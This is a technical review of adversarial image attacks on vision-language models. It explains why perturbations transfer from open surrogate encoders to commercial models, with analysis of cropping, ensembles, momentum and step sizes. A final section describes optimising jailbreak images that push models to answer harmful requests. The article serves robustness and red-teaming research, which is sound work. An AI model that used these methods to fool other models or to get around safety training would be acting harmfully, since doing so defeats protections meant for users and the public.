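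Zhao and colleagues provide indirect evidence on commercial VLMs by trying matched pairs of CLIP encoders as surrogates on Claude 3.7. Changing the surrogates' patch size more than quadrupled the success rate. The victim and budget stayed the same, so m and g in the formula were unchanged and only a can have risen.

Comparisons between victims are harder to interpret, because the transfer budget depends on both the white-box budget and the alignment. A victim with a transfer budget of ε = 10 might have a white-box budget of 0.5 and an alignment of 0.05, or a white-box budget of 2 and an alignment of 0.2. The second model is four times as robust against an attacker who has its weights, but both are equally robust against a transfer attacker.

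## Why do simple gradient attacks fail even at larger budgets?

AttackVLM, which matches the whole image to the target on a single encoder, succeeded on at most 5% of pairs even at ε = 16 in the tests by Li and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues. The usual explanation is that the attack overfits to the surrogate. An optimiser run against only one model will use any change that improves the score on that model, including changes that affect other models differently or not at all.

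A single pixel value can illustrate this. Suppose that raising it changes each surrogate's similarity to the target by an amount with two parts, one common to all models and one peculiar to that surrogate. The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary:

| Surrogate | Shared part | Peculiar part | Total | Direction of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −3 | −2 | down |
| B | +1 | +1 | +2 | up |
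| C | +1 | +2 | +3 | up |
| Average of the three | +1 | 0 | +1 | up |

An attack on surrogate A alone lowers the value, because the response specific to A outweighs the one it shares with the other surrogates. This improves the score on A but works against the shared response, which a victim model is likely to have too. A larger ε lets the attack move the value further in the wrong direction. An attack on all three surrogates raises the value, because their individual responses cancel out and leave the shared one.

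Most remedies for overfitting work roughly by averaging the gradient over several models, views of the image, steps or nearby points, so that the response shared across models makes up more of it. If this works, the gradient aligns more closely with the victim's. With real models, averaging cancels only some of the source models' peculiarities, and the victim has peculiarities of its own.

### High scores on the surrogate, low success on the victim

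The benchmark of image classifiers by Wang and colleagues shows that an attack's success on the surrogate is a poor predictor of its transfer to other models. They ran each attack on the same 1,000 images at ε = 16, mostly with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table gives the share of images that fooled ResNet-50 and the average share that fooled seven other classifiers with ordinary training. All the attacks are untargeted.

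| Attack | Main idea | ResNet-50 | Seven victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 49% | 29% |
| I-FGSM | Repeated steps | 100% | 20% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 100% | 34% |
| TIM | Smoothing the gradient | 98% | 31% |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 99% | 51% |
| SSM | Random changes to the image's frequencies | 98% | 76% |
| DEM | Averaging over several resized copies | 100% | 76% |
| L2T | Learned combinations of transformations | 100% | 85% |
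| MEF | Searching for a flat region of the loss | 99% | 87% |
| OPS | Many transformations with random noise | 100% | 96% |

I-FGSM, the simple gradient attack, fooled the surrogate twice as often as FGSM but fooled the victims less often. Its repeated steps can closely fit the details of ResNet-50, which FGSM's single step is too crude to do. The other attacks also fooled the surrogate on nearly every image, but their average success on the victims ranged from 31% to 96%.

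The gap is even wider for targeted attacks. The SU attack produced the chosen label on ResNet-50 for every image but averaged a 5% success rate on the seven victim models. L2T also reached 100% on ResNet-50 and averaged 78% on the victims.

Li and colleagues found the same problem with VLMs. They compared four versions of their attack, which cropped the perturbed image, the target image, both or neither. The version that cropped neither, and so always matched whole images, produced the highest similarity to the target on the surrogate models but the lowest success rate on the victim models.

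Li and colleagues also examined failed perturbations from AttackVLM, AnyAttack and SSA-CWA. These followed a nearly uniform distribution, emphasised no particular structure and contained few recognisable details of the target. The researchers concluded that a victim model either ignores such a pattern or misreads it.

The patterns only look like noise. AttackVLM optimises its perturbation to resemble the target as closely as possible, as measured by its surrogate model. This fits the overfitting explanation, but it doesn't show that uniformity makes an attack fail. Matching the whole image on a narrow set of models could cause both the uniform pattern and the failure.

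### Varied views of the image

At every step, M-Attack takes a random crop of the perturbed image, enlarges it to full size and matches it to the target or to a crop of the target. A pattern that works only at one exact position and scale may score well in one crop but not in the next, so later steps tend to undo it, while changes that help in many crops build up.

M-Attack relies on its crops overlapping. When each crop covered 10% to 40% of the image, the attack succeeded on 57% of images against GPT-4o, 63% against Gemini 2.0 and none against Claude 3.5. When each covered at least half of the image, the rates were 95%, 78% and 26%. Larger crops share more pixels, especially near the centre, where the perturbation gradually concentrates, and the parts they don't share add variety.

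Li and colleagues also replaced cropping with other transformations. Rotating or shifting the image worked reasonably well, but random colour changes gave much lower success rates, so variety alone is not enough. Unlike colour changes, the useful transformations all move the image's content relative to the surrogate's patches.

Most attacks failed without crops of the perturbed image, but removing the target crops made only a marginal difference.

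Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for local matching, but it can't by itself explain why cropping improves transfer. They show that, under certain assumptions, matching two images piece by piece gives a distance between their features no greater than matching them as wholes. But that distance is measured in the surrogate's features, and in their own experiment the closest overall match on the surrogate transferred worst.

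### Ensembles and the choice of surrogate

An ensemble directly applies the averaging in the pixel example. When Li and colleagues removed the ensemble from M-Attack, its success and keyword rates fell by 40%. They don't say whether the drop is relative or in percentage points, but the difference is small on GPT-4o, where a rate of 95% would fall to 57% or 55%. Both are far above AttackVLM's 2%, so cropping accounts for much of the improvement even with a single surrogate. Li and colleagues report that cropping and the ensemble together improve the attack by more than the sum of their separate gains.

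The benchmark of classifiers better isolates the effect of using an ensemble. A momentum attack with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate fooled four vision transformers on an average of 23% of images, and using four surrogates raised the average to 54%. All four surrogates were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, while vision transformers cut it into patches, so the ensemble also helped against a different type of model.

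Adding surrogates helps most when they cover different kinds of victim. Removing M-Attack's coarsest encoder, the one with 32-pixel patches, reduced its success rate on Claude 3.5 from 26% to 3%, while removing the encoder with 16-pixel patches reduced it only to 17%. When Li and colleagues replaced one CLIP model with BLIP-2, which has a different design, results improved on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 but worsened on Claude 3.5.

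Zhao and colleagues tested perturbations made on each of ten open encoders against the other nine. Perturbations transferred worst between encoders with different patch sizes, especially from finer to coarser patches. Those made on the two coarse encoders, which use 32-pixel patches, scored 0.49 and 0.58 on each other, while those from the other eight encoders scored 0.21 to 0.39 on these two. Perturbations from the coarse encoders scored 0.53 to 0.61 on the encoders with 16-pixel patches, so a coarse encoder can be a good surrogate for a finer one even when the reverse is not true.

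The results on commercial models support the same conclusion. Adding one encoder with 14-pixel patches and one with 16-pixel patches to the coarse CLIP pair raised the success rate from 79% to 99% on GPT-4o and from 59% to 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate on Claude 3.7 stayed about the same, at 67%.

Five other sets of four encoders, all containing the same coarse pair, did nearly as well, succeeding on 97% to 99% of images with GPT-4o, 59% to 73% with Claude and 90% to 96% with Gemini. Once the set included the coarse pair and some finer encoders, the exact choice mattered little for these victims. However, Zhao and colleagues used results on these three commercial models to choose their final set, so the rates may slightly overstate how well it would do on untested victims. The tests on the GPT-6 models avoid this problem because those models weren't used to choose the set.

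### Why overlapping crops give different gradients

M-Attack depends on changes that help in many crops, but Zhao and colleagues found that its gradients barely agree from one crop to the next. They kept the target fixed and compared the gradients from two random crops of the same perturbed image. Once the overlap between the crops (the area they share divided by the total area they cover) fell below 0.8, the cosine between the gradients was below 0.1. In M-Attack itself, where the target crop also changes, the cosine between gradients at successive steps was almost zero. These results are averages over 200 runs.

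Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the fixed patch grid that vision transformers use. If an encoder has 16-pixel patches and the crop moves 8 pixels to the right, half the content of each patch falls in a neighbouring patch, so every patch gives the encoder a different input. The encoder then compares patches with one another, which spreads the differences across the whole image. Its gradients also have sharp spikes at a few pixels, so two similar patterns a few pixels apart can have a cosine similarity near zero.

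ResNet-50's gradients stayed consistent when large regions overlapped. ResNet-50 has no patch grid, so this result supports the explanation, but the model also differs from a vision transformer in other ways. The crops also vary in size before the attack enlarges them, so changes of scale may cause some of the disagreement.

The second cause is cropping the target image, which changes the attack's goal, whereas cropping the perturbed image changes the view being optimised. If one crop of a photograph of a car in the snow contains mostly car and the next mostly snow, successive steps push the perturbed image toward different things. M-Attack-V2 keeps the target nearly whole and adds a few similar images as extra targets, which gives some variety without changing the goal as much.

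### How much averaging over crops helps

M-Attack-V2 also averages the gradients of several crops before each step. Zhao and colleagues treat the gradient from one crop as the sum of μ, the average over all possible crops, and a residual that depends on the particular crop. Let σ² be the average squared length of the residual, and let r be the average correlation between the residuals of two crops. For the mean of K crop gradients, they give the bound

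variance ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · r · σ²

The proof expands the squared length of the averaged residual. This produces K terms that compare a residual with itself, each averaging σ², and K(K − 1) terms that compare two different residuals, each at most rσ² on average. Dividing the total by K² gives the bound. For K = 10 and r = 0.1,

σ²/10 + (9/10) · 0.1 · σ² = 0.10σ² + 0.09σ² = 0.19σ²

Averaging ten crops would thus remove at least 81% of the variance. With 100 crops, the upper bound on the remaining variance falls to about 0.11σ², but it stays above 0.10σ² however many crops are averaged, because the correlated part doesn't average out.

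The value of 0.1 is only an example, not the measured cosine between gradients, which also includes the shared direction μ. If the attack draws its crops independently from the same image, the cross terms between residuals average to zero and the variance is exactly σ²/K. For ten crops that is 0.10σ², about half the bound.

In M-Attack-V2, the cosine similarity between successive gradients rose from almost zero to about 0.2. Averaging over crops could produce this rise even if each crop's gradient were as erratic as before. Suppose the crops are independent and the mean gradient μ has a squared length of 0.025σ², where σ² is the total variance of a single crop's gradient. Two single-crop gradients would then have a typical cosine of 0.025/1.025, or about 0.02, while two ten-crop averages would have a typical cosine of 0.025/0.125, or 0.2.

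The effect on success rates is less dramatic. Zhao and colleagues removed parts of M-Attack-V2 and tested the result on 100 pairs:

| Version | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 68% | 58% |
| Without averaging over crops | 57% | 44% |
| Without averaging or extra targets | 49% | 32% |
| Without momentum | 70% | 46% |

Runs of the full attack on GPT-6 Luna differed by as much as 18 points, so only the 26-point loss from removing both averaging and the extra targets clearly exceeds that variation. The 19-point loss on GPT-6 Astra also exceeds the variation between runs on that model. It is uncertain how much averaging and the extra targets each contribute.

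More crops bring diminishing returns. Going from 5 to 40 independent crops divides the variance by eight, but it raised success only from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol, with no consistent trend on GPT-6 Luna. The variance bound concerns only the surrogates, which helps explain the limited gains. Averaging estimates μ more accurately, but μ itself may align poorly with the victim's gradient.

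### Momentum, flat optima and local features

Momentum strengthens directions that recur over many steps and weakens one-off directions. On the seven victim classifiers, it raised the simple attack's average success rate from 20% to 34%. On commercial models the evidence is mixed. Adding momentum to M-Attack raised its success rate on Gemini 2.0 from 78% to 91% but lowered it on Claude 3.5 from 29% to 20%. With M-Attack-V2, momentum raised the rate on Claude 3.7 from 46% to 57% and lowered it on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 90% to 87%. Of these four differences, all but the gain on Gemini 2.0 could be due to chance. Momentum may add little to attacks that take hundreds of small steps, because the perturbation is already the sum of many updates.

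Some attacks instead search for flat optima, where nearby perturbations work almost as well on the surrogate. At a sharp optimum, a slight change to the perturbation makes it much less effective. If the victim's loss resembles a slightly shifted version of the surrogate's, a perturbation at a flat optimum is more likely to still work on the victim. MEF, which takes this approach, had the best results of the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark.

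CWA also searches for flat optima and is designed to bring those of different surrogates closer together, but it did worse than a simple averaging ensemble. With the same four surrogates, it fooled the four vision transformers on an average of 40% of images, compared with 54% for the averaging ensemble, so aiming for flat optima evidently doesn't guarantee better transfer.

FOA-Attack matches local features, the vectors for individual patches of the target, in addition to the vector for the whole target. This should transfer more of the content, because a single vector can lose much of the target's detail. On 1,000 pairs, FOA-Attack had a success rate 4 to 8 points higher than M-Attack on four of five commercial models. On the fifth, GPT-6 Luna, it succeeded on 24% of pairs, compared with 32% for M-Attack. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences, but FOA-Attack's developers supplied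 its images, so the two attacks may have differed in more than the matching of local features.

### What equal conditions revealed

DEM was one of the first methods in the benchmark to average over transformed copies of the image, and 7 of the 15 later methods in its category had lower overall averages. Wang and colleagues suggest that some attacks looked stronger in their original papers because the comparisons left out relevant competing methods. Researchers sometimes compared image-transforming attacks with only gradient-modifying attacks, which tend to be weaker.

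Their ensemble results don't fully support their conclusion that four methods with adaptive weights or extra constraints on the gradients outperform simple averaging. In their table, the overall average is 66.8% for simple averaging and 59.7%, 65.3%, 66.2% and 67.1% for the four methods, so only one does better, by 0.3 points. A different method, which samples many variants of a surrogate, reached 74.1%.

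The benchmark fixed the number of steps, but attacks such as DEM compute several gradients per step. Some of their advantage may come from the extra computation.

The rankings may also change with the attacker's goal. OPS had the highest untargeted success rate, at 96%, but it succeeded only 24% of the time when it had to produce a chosen label, compared with 78% for L2T. The best untargeted attack on classifiers may therefore not be a good starting point for making a VLM describe a chosen image.

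### Smoother surrogates

Training the surrogate differently can also reduce overfitting. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang and colleagues examined surrogates trained with increasingly large perturbations. As the perturbations grew, smoothness, measured by the largest curvature of the loss around an image, improved quickly and then levelled off, but the similarity between the surrogate's and the victims' gradients kept falling. This would explain why slightly robust surrogates make attacks more successful and why success declines as the training perturbations grow further, though they call this explanation a conjecture.

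The table gives targeted success rates for other variations in training, with attacks at ε = 16 transferred from a small surrogate, ResNet-18, to a larger relative, ResNet-50, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

| Training of the surrogate | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% |
| Strong CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into each other | 4% |
| Adversarial training | 77% |
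| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours flat regions in the space of weights | 92% |
| SAM with a penalty on sensitivity to the input | 98% |

The architecture and attack stayed the same, so the difference came from the training alone. CutMix usually improves accuracy on new images, but it made the surrogate's gradients less like the victim's, so a more accurate model is not always a better surrogate.

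These findings largely complement the overfitting explanation, because an irregular loss surface and gradients unlike the target's are both peculiarities of a surrogate that a perturbation can overfit to. However, Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used ordinary encoders, so their results don't show whether perturbations made with slightly robust encoders would fool commercial VLMs more often.

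### Frequency content

Another possible explanation is that simple gradient attacks exploit responses of the surrogate that other models don't share, and that these are mainly responses to high frequencies, or fine changes from one pixel to the next. If so, removing high frequencies from the perturbation and leaving the low ones, which are gradual changes across the image, should improve transfer.

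The benchmark gives this idea limited support. TIM smooths the gradient, which suppresses fine patterns, but its average success rate on the seven ordinary victims was 31%, slightly below the 34% for momentum alone. It did raise the success rate from 13% to 32% against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then reconstructs it, which tends to erase fine detail. Smoothing seems most useful when something removes fine patterns before the victim processes the image.

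SSM, which randomly alters the image's frequencies at each step, did much better, at 76%. But DEM reached the same rate by averaging over resized copies, without targeting frequencies. SSM's benefit may therefore come largely from using varied versions of the image.

SSA-CWA combines SSM's frequency changes with CWA's ensemble and search for flat optima, but these remedies were not enough on GPT-4o, where its targeted success rate was only 9%, compared with 95% for M-Attack. The two attacks used different surrogates, so the gap can't be attributed to M-Attack's cropping alone.

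## What do step size and number of steps change?

An attack can also fail because it changes pixel values by much less than the limit ε allows. The step size α and the number of steps n determine how far a pixel value moves. Most tests on commercial models used about α = 1 and n = 300, but a few varied these settings.

### How far a pixel value travels

This arithmetic is an illustration, not a finding from the papers. It assumes that the steps are signed, as in I-FGSM, and that each step's sign does not depend on how far the value has already moved.

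If the gradient has the same sign at every step, the value reaches the limit after ε/α steps. If the sign flips at random, most of the moves cancel. After n steps, the value has moved by α(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ), where each s is +1 or −1. Squaring the sum in brackets gives n terms equal to 1, plus cross terms such as s₁s₂ that average to zero. The mean squared distance is therefore α²n, and the typical distance is α√n. For ε = 16 and n = 300:

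| Step size α | Steps to the limit, constant sign | Typical drift after 300 steps, random sign, no clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 8.7 |
| 1 | 16 | 17.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 34.6 |

With a constant sign, 300 steps are more than enough to reach the limit at any of these step sizes. With random signs and α = 0.25, the value rarely gets near the limit, and its average change is about 3.5 levels. At α = 1, clipping takes effect, and the value is about equally likely to end up anywhere between −16 and +16, for an average change of about 8 levels. When the signs are inconsistent, small steps therefore act much like a smaller budget.

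Real gradients fall between these extremes. If the sign is positive on 55% of the steps, then after 300 steps the value has typically moved up 165 times and down 135 times, a net shift of 30α, while the random part is about 17α. Their ratio doesn't depend on α, so until clipping takes effect, larger steps enlarge the perturbation without improving its direction. More steps do improve the direction, because the consistent part grows with n and the random part only with √n. This helps against a victim only if it shares the consistent part.

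M-Attack should be close to the random case, since the cosine between its successive gradients is almost zero. Its average change at α = 1 was indeed about 8 levels. That doesn't prove its gradients are random, because a slight but consistent bias in their direction would hardly alter the average.

### Step sizes on commercial models

Li and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues each ran M-Attack with several step sizes at ε = 16. The largest was α = 2 in the first test (the top two rows) and α = 1.275 in the second. These are the success rates:

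| Victim | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Largest α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 84% | 95% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 58% | 75% | 78% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46% | 71% | 87% | 86% |
| Grok 4.7 | 67% | 89% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 36% | 35% | 37% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29% | 32% | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 31% | 41% | 21% | 39% |

Small steps clearly made M-Attack less effective on the first four models, and increasing α to 1 gave most of the gain from larger steps. Results on Claude 3.5 were similar, with a success rate of 7% at α = 0.25, 29% at α = 0.75 and 26% at α = 1. The last two rates are too close to show which setting is better.

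Success on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok fell about as much as it would with a smaller budget. With α = 0.25 and ε = 16, M-Attack succeeded on 46% of pairs with Gemini and 67% with Grok. With the usual step size and half the budget (ε = 8), the rates were 47% and 75%. The illustration predicts similar average changes in the two cases, about 3.5 and 4.2 levels.

The GPT-6 models show no steady trend with step size. At α = 1, M-Attack succeeded on 35% of pairs with GPT-6 Astra and 31% with GPT-6.1 Sol in this test, but on 40% with each in the main comparison. These differences between runs are about as large as those between step sizes. GPT-6 Luna's low rate at α = 1 also looks unrepresentative, since M-Attack reached 32% on 1,000 pairs at the same setting. This variation could hide a modest benefit from larger steps, but not a gain like the one on Gemini.

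M-Attack-V2 was much less sensitive to step size. Its success rate stayed between 90% and 100% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, between 98% and 100% on Grok and between 64% and 79% on the GPT-6 models. Small steps were enough to change the subject of the description, but larger ones conveyed more of its details. Between α = 0.25 and α = 1.275, the share of descriptions containing every target keyword rose from 36% to 49% on Gemini and from 38% to 51% on Grok.

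Other attacks gained little or nothing from larger steps. AttackVLM stayed at 0% to 3% at every step size Li and colleagues tested. SSA-CWA rose from 8% to 12% on GPT-6 Astra as the steps grew, though a gain that small could be due to chance. On Grok, SSA-CWA ranged from 26% to 30%, with no clear trend.

### Taking more steps

Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of steps. M-Attack-V2 had a higher success rate with 100 steps than M-Attack had with 500, on all three victim models in the main test and on GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. M-Attack became notably less effective with only 100 or 200 steps.

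The shorter run uses more computation. M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from ten crops at each step, so 100 steps use 1,000 crop gradients, twice as many as 500 steps of M-Attack. By the researchers' formula for computation, which also counts the extra target images, the shorter run needs more than three times as much. The result therefore shows that each averaged step is more effective, but not that the newer attack needs less computation overall.

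More computation doesn't guarantee better transfer either. SSA-CWA took about 546 seconds per image on one graphics card and M-Attack about 22, yet SSA-CWA did worse on every commercial model tested.

Li and colleagues found that running M-Attack for another 200 steps improved its results by about 10% on Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5 and brought its success rate on GPT-4o close to 100%. Even with only 100 steps, M-Attack beat AttackVLM and SSA-CWA.

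Targeted attacks on classifiers show more clearly which attacks benefit from extra steps. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) introduced RAP, which steers the optimisation toward flat optima by computing each gradient after adding a small change that works against the attack. The table gives success rates for perturbations made on ResNet-50 and tested on Inception v3. Admix blends a little of another picture into the image before computing each gradient.

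| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Momentum | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Random resizing and padding | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Admix | 1.4% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Admix with RAP from step 100 | 1.4% | 5.7% | 18.5% | 19.6% |

Running the plain attack for forty times as many steps did not improve it. Admix improved until about step 100 and then levelled off, and adding RAP at that point more than tripled its success rate. Extra steps evidently help only when the gradients reflect something the victim model has in common with the open model.

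### One large step or many small ones

The oldest evidence seems to favour a single step. Kurakin and colleagues made perturbations on each of four related classifiers at ε = 16 and tested them on the other three. Single-step FGSM had transfer rates of 47% to 59%. The basic iterated attack, with α = 1 and 20 steps, had rates of 30% to 46%. Iterating towards the least likely label gave only 9% to 15%, although that attack fooled the surrogate on nearly every image. They concluded that single-step attacks are best against a black box and suggested that iterated attacks might overfit to the surrogate's parameters, but they did not test this explanation.

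Part of FGSM's lead comes from how Kurakin and colleagues measured it. The transfer rate counts only images that fooled the surrogate, and FGSM fooled it less often, which probably left a set of easier images. When they counted the victim's errors on all images instead, FGSM still led, with an average error rate of 51% against 46% for the basic iterated attack. The gap was wider, 26% against 17%, when an error meant that the correct label was missing from the victim's top five guesses.

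FGSM may also have transferred better because its perturbation was larger. It moves nearly every value by the full 16 levels, whereas a value whose sign flips at random over 20 steps of α = 1 typically drifts only about 4.5 levels. Many later tests set α = ε/n, which widens this gap because the random drift becomes ε/√n and shrinks as the attacker adds steps. In such tests, a fall in transfer could reflect both overfitting and a smaller perturbation.

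### Momentum

Dong, Liao and colleagues offered an answer in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). Their untargeted method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and takes the sign of that total:

gᵢ₊₁ = μgᵢ + ∇ₓL(xᵢ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xᵢ, y)‖₁

xᵢ₊₁ = Clip( xᵢ + α · sign(gᵢ₊₁) )

Dividing by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, gives every step's gradient the same overall weight. The factor μ sets how quickly old gradients fade, and at μ = 1 they don't fade at all. Here is an invented example for one pixel value, with μ = 1, α = 1 and gradients already scaled:

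| Step | Gradient | Change so far, I-FGSM | Running total | Change so far, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 | +4 | +3 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | +3 | +4 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | +2 | +5 |

I-FGSM gives weak and strong gradients the same influence and ends slightly below the starting value. Momentum keeps raising the value because the gradients sum to +2.

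Dong, Liao and colleagues computed perturbations on Inception v3 at ε = 16 with 1 to 10 steps. As the number of steps grew, I-FGSM's success on other classifiers gradually fell, while the success of MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, stayed high. They present this as evidence that iterated attacks overfit and that momentum reduces this. However, momentum also changes pixel values more. In tests by Li and colleagues, adding it to M-Attack raised the root-mean-square change from about 9 levels to 12. Some of momentum's benefit in short attacks may therefore come from larger changes within the ε limit.

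### What later tests of step size found

Researchers have since found different best step sizes for different attacks. Wu and colleagues tested targeted iterated attacks on ensembles of classifiers at ε = 20 and found that the best step size was about 15, which lets a pixel value cross its whole allowed range in three steps. With a step size of 5, taking more steps made transfer worse, but with large step sizes it improved transfer. The researchers suggest that small steps let the attack settle into a solution specific to the surrogates, while large steps keep it moving. Steps that were too large also reduced success.

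Two other studies seem to disagree about how step size affects momentum attacks. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) found that a momentum attack with random resizing transferred better with smaller steps, while the version without momentum was insensitive to step size. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) found that several momentum attacks improved with larger steps. But the 2018 experiment used n = ε/α steps, so it took more steps when they were smaller, and its result can't separate the effect of step size from that of the number of steps.

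The best step size also depends on the victim model. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) compared 10 and 50 steps at ten step sizes, using an attack that combined momentum with several other techniques. Taking 50 steps instead of 10 raised success on undefended classifiers by an average of 6.9%. Large steps worked better than small ones on undefended classifiers but worse on defended ones.

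*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example* (2023) tested I-FGSM with large steps that shrank during the attack, which gives the most weight to gradients near the clean image. This version still transferred worse than FGSM or I-FGSM with only a few steps.

### Cause or symptom?

A small step size can cause an attack to fail. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, increasing only the step size α nearly doubled M-Attack's success rate. But M-Attack already had useful directions and needed to move further along them. The usual settings of α = 1 and 300 steps are large enough, so a poor step size doesn't explain most of the published failures. At those settings, AttackVLM perturbed images more on average than M-Attack did, and it still failed.

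The results on GPT-6 Astra are similar. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 64% of pairs at its worst step size and M-Attack on 37% at its best, so tuning α could not close the gap.

M-Attack's sensitivity to α probably comes from inconsistent gradients. M-Attack-V2 averages over crops, which makes its successive gradients more alike. Its pixel values should therefore change more steadily and cover the same distance with smaller steps, which would explain why α matters less. This is Zhao and colleagues' interpretation of the results.

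The comparison doesn't settle the point, because the two attacks also use different surrogates and update rules. M-Attack takes signed steps, while M-Attack-V2 uses Adam, an optimiser that moves a value by nearly α when recent gradients agree and by much less when they don't. When Zhao and colleagues gave M-Attack-V2 signed steps instead, its success rate fell only from 99% to 98% on GPT-4o, but from 67% to 46% on Claude 3.7. They did not repeat the step-size test with that version.

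Running M-Attack for longer at α = 0.25 would test the explanation more directly. If its pixel values moved steadily, 1,200 steps would take them as far as 300 steps at α = 1. If they drifted at random, they would need 4,800 steps to move that far.

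## Why do jailbreak images transfer less than false descriptions?

The attacks described so far make a VLM report something that isn't in the picture. A jailbreak makes a model comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. To attempt one, an attacker can type the request as text and attach an image optimised to draw out a harmful answer. Such images work very well on the open models used to compute them, but they have mostly failed on other models, even when the perturbation could be any size.

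### Two routes through the model

To produce a false description, the attacker only has to mislead the vision encoder, because the connector and the language model then describe whatever the encoder's output represents. Every VLM has learned to do this, so the attacker doesn't need to know how a particular one does it.

No developer trains a VLM to treat a picture as permission to ignore its safety training. A jailbreak image has to exploit an accidental weakness in how the language model reacts to unusual input, and the attacker finds that weakness by computing gradients through the whole surrogate. Let f be the encoder, c the connector and v = c(f(x)) the vectors that the language model receives for an image x. If L is the loss on the model's answer, the chain rule gives

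∇ₓL = J_fᵀ · J_cᵀ · ∇ᵥL

J_f measures how the encoder's output changes with each pixel value, J_c measures how the connector's output changes with its input, and ∇ᵥL measures how the loss changes with the vectors entering the language model. AttackVLM and M-Attack compute their gradients from encoders alone. A jailbreak's gradient depends on all three factors, so a difference between surrogate and victim in any of them can push the perturbation in a direction that doesn't work on the victim.

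### More than 40 models, almost no transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of whether jailbreak images transfer, reported in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They used more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves. Most of the models came from Prismatic, a family of VLMs that combines different encoders, language models and training recipes, so they could vary one component at a time.

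They looked for universal images, meaning that a single image should work with many different requests. For requests qₙ with harmful answers aₙ, they minimised

L(image) = − Σₖ Σₙ log pₖ(aₙ | qₙ, image)

where pₖ is the probability that the k-th attacked model gives that answer. They then tested the image on requests that they had not used in the optimisation. Claude 3 Opus rated each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful and useful to the person asking), and they rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 100%. These percentages are therefore average scores and not success rates. A score of 87.5%, for example, corresponds to an average rating of 4.5.

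In the first experiment, the researchers attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. The image jailbroke the attacked model every time, in fewer than 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. It had little or no effect on the other models, even those that shared an encoder or a language model with the attacked VLM. This held for all three sets of requests, and whether the image started as a photograph or random noise.

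In these results, images quickly jailbroke the models they were made for, so the target models were not hard to jailbreak. The images failed on other models because they were made for a different one.

Schaeffer and colleagues then optimised images on three ensembles of eight VLMs each. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its ensemble and none outside it. Ensembles improve transfer for attacks on classifiers and attacks that produce false descriptions, but they did not improve it here. Jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, and the loss ended at the same level.

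### Where the images did transfer

The researchers next looked for easier cases. They took VLMs with the same encoder, the same language model and the same random starting weights in the connector, and changed one detail of the training. On the attacked model, the score reached about 87.5%. These are the results on its near-copies:

| How the victim's training differed | Score without the attack | Score with the image |
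|---|---|---|
| Additional training data | about 15% | 40–60% |
| Three passes through the data instead of one | about 30% | about 40% |
| Connector trained alone first | not stated | no transfer |

Training the victim for three passes through the same data instead of one was enough to remove most of the effect. Victims trained for 1.25 or 1.5 passes, which were closer to the attacked model, were more susceptible.

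Schaeffer and colleagues also attacked groups of these related models, always leaving out the intended victim. Transfer improved as the group grew from one model to two and then eight. With eight, the score came close to the maximum on every victim except the one whose connector had been trained alone first, where the attack still had no effect. Transfer is therefore possible, but an attacker would need several near-copies of the victim, which outsiders don't have for closed commercial models. The researchers had no precise definition of "highly similar".

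### A larger budget would not have helped

The paper's detailed description of the method gives no perturbation budget. It lists an "epsilon" among the settings, but this is a small constant in the Adam optimiser and does not limit how much a pixel value can change. Some images also started as random noise, so they had no clean photograph to stay close to.

In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) set no limit on how much the image could be distorted. They attacked Chameleon-7B, a VLM that has no separately trained connector. It converts an image into 1,024 discrete tokens, the same kind of units it uses for text. Their best universal images raised the share of harmful answers on 80 test requests from 2.5% to 72.5%.

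On the larger Chameleon-30B, the images produced no harmful answers. LLaVA-1.6 gave harmful answers to 10% of requests, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request in 80.

Part of this test is weak evidence. Chameleon's conversion of images into tokens has no usable gradient, so Rando and colleagues trained a small network to stand in for it. With one version of that network, images made for individual requests worked on 70% of requests while the network was in place, but on none when Chameleon-7B processed the images normally. Images that fail on the model they were made on are unlikely to work on other models. With the other version, about 48% still worked under normal processing, and universal images made with it also failed to transfer. Chameleon-30B is also unusually hard to jailbreak, since it refused nearly 99% of requests without an attack.

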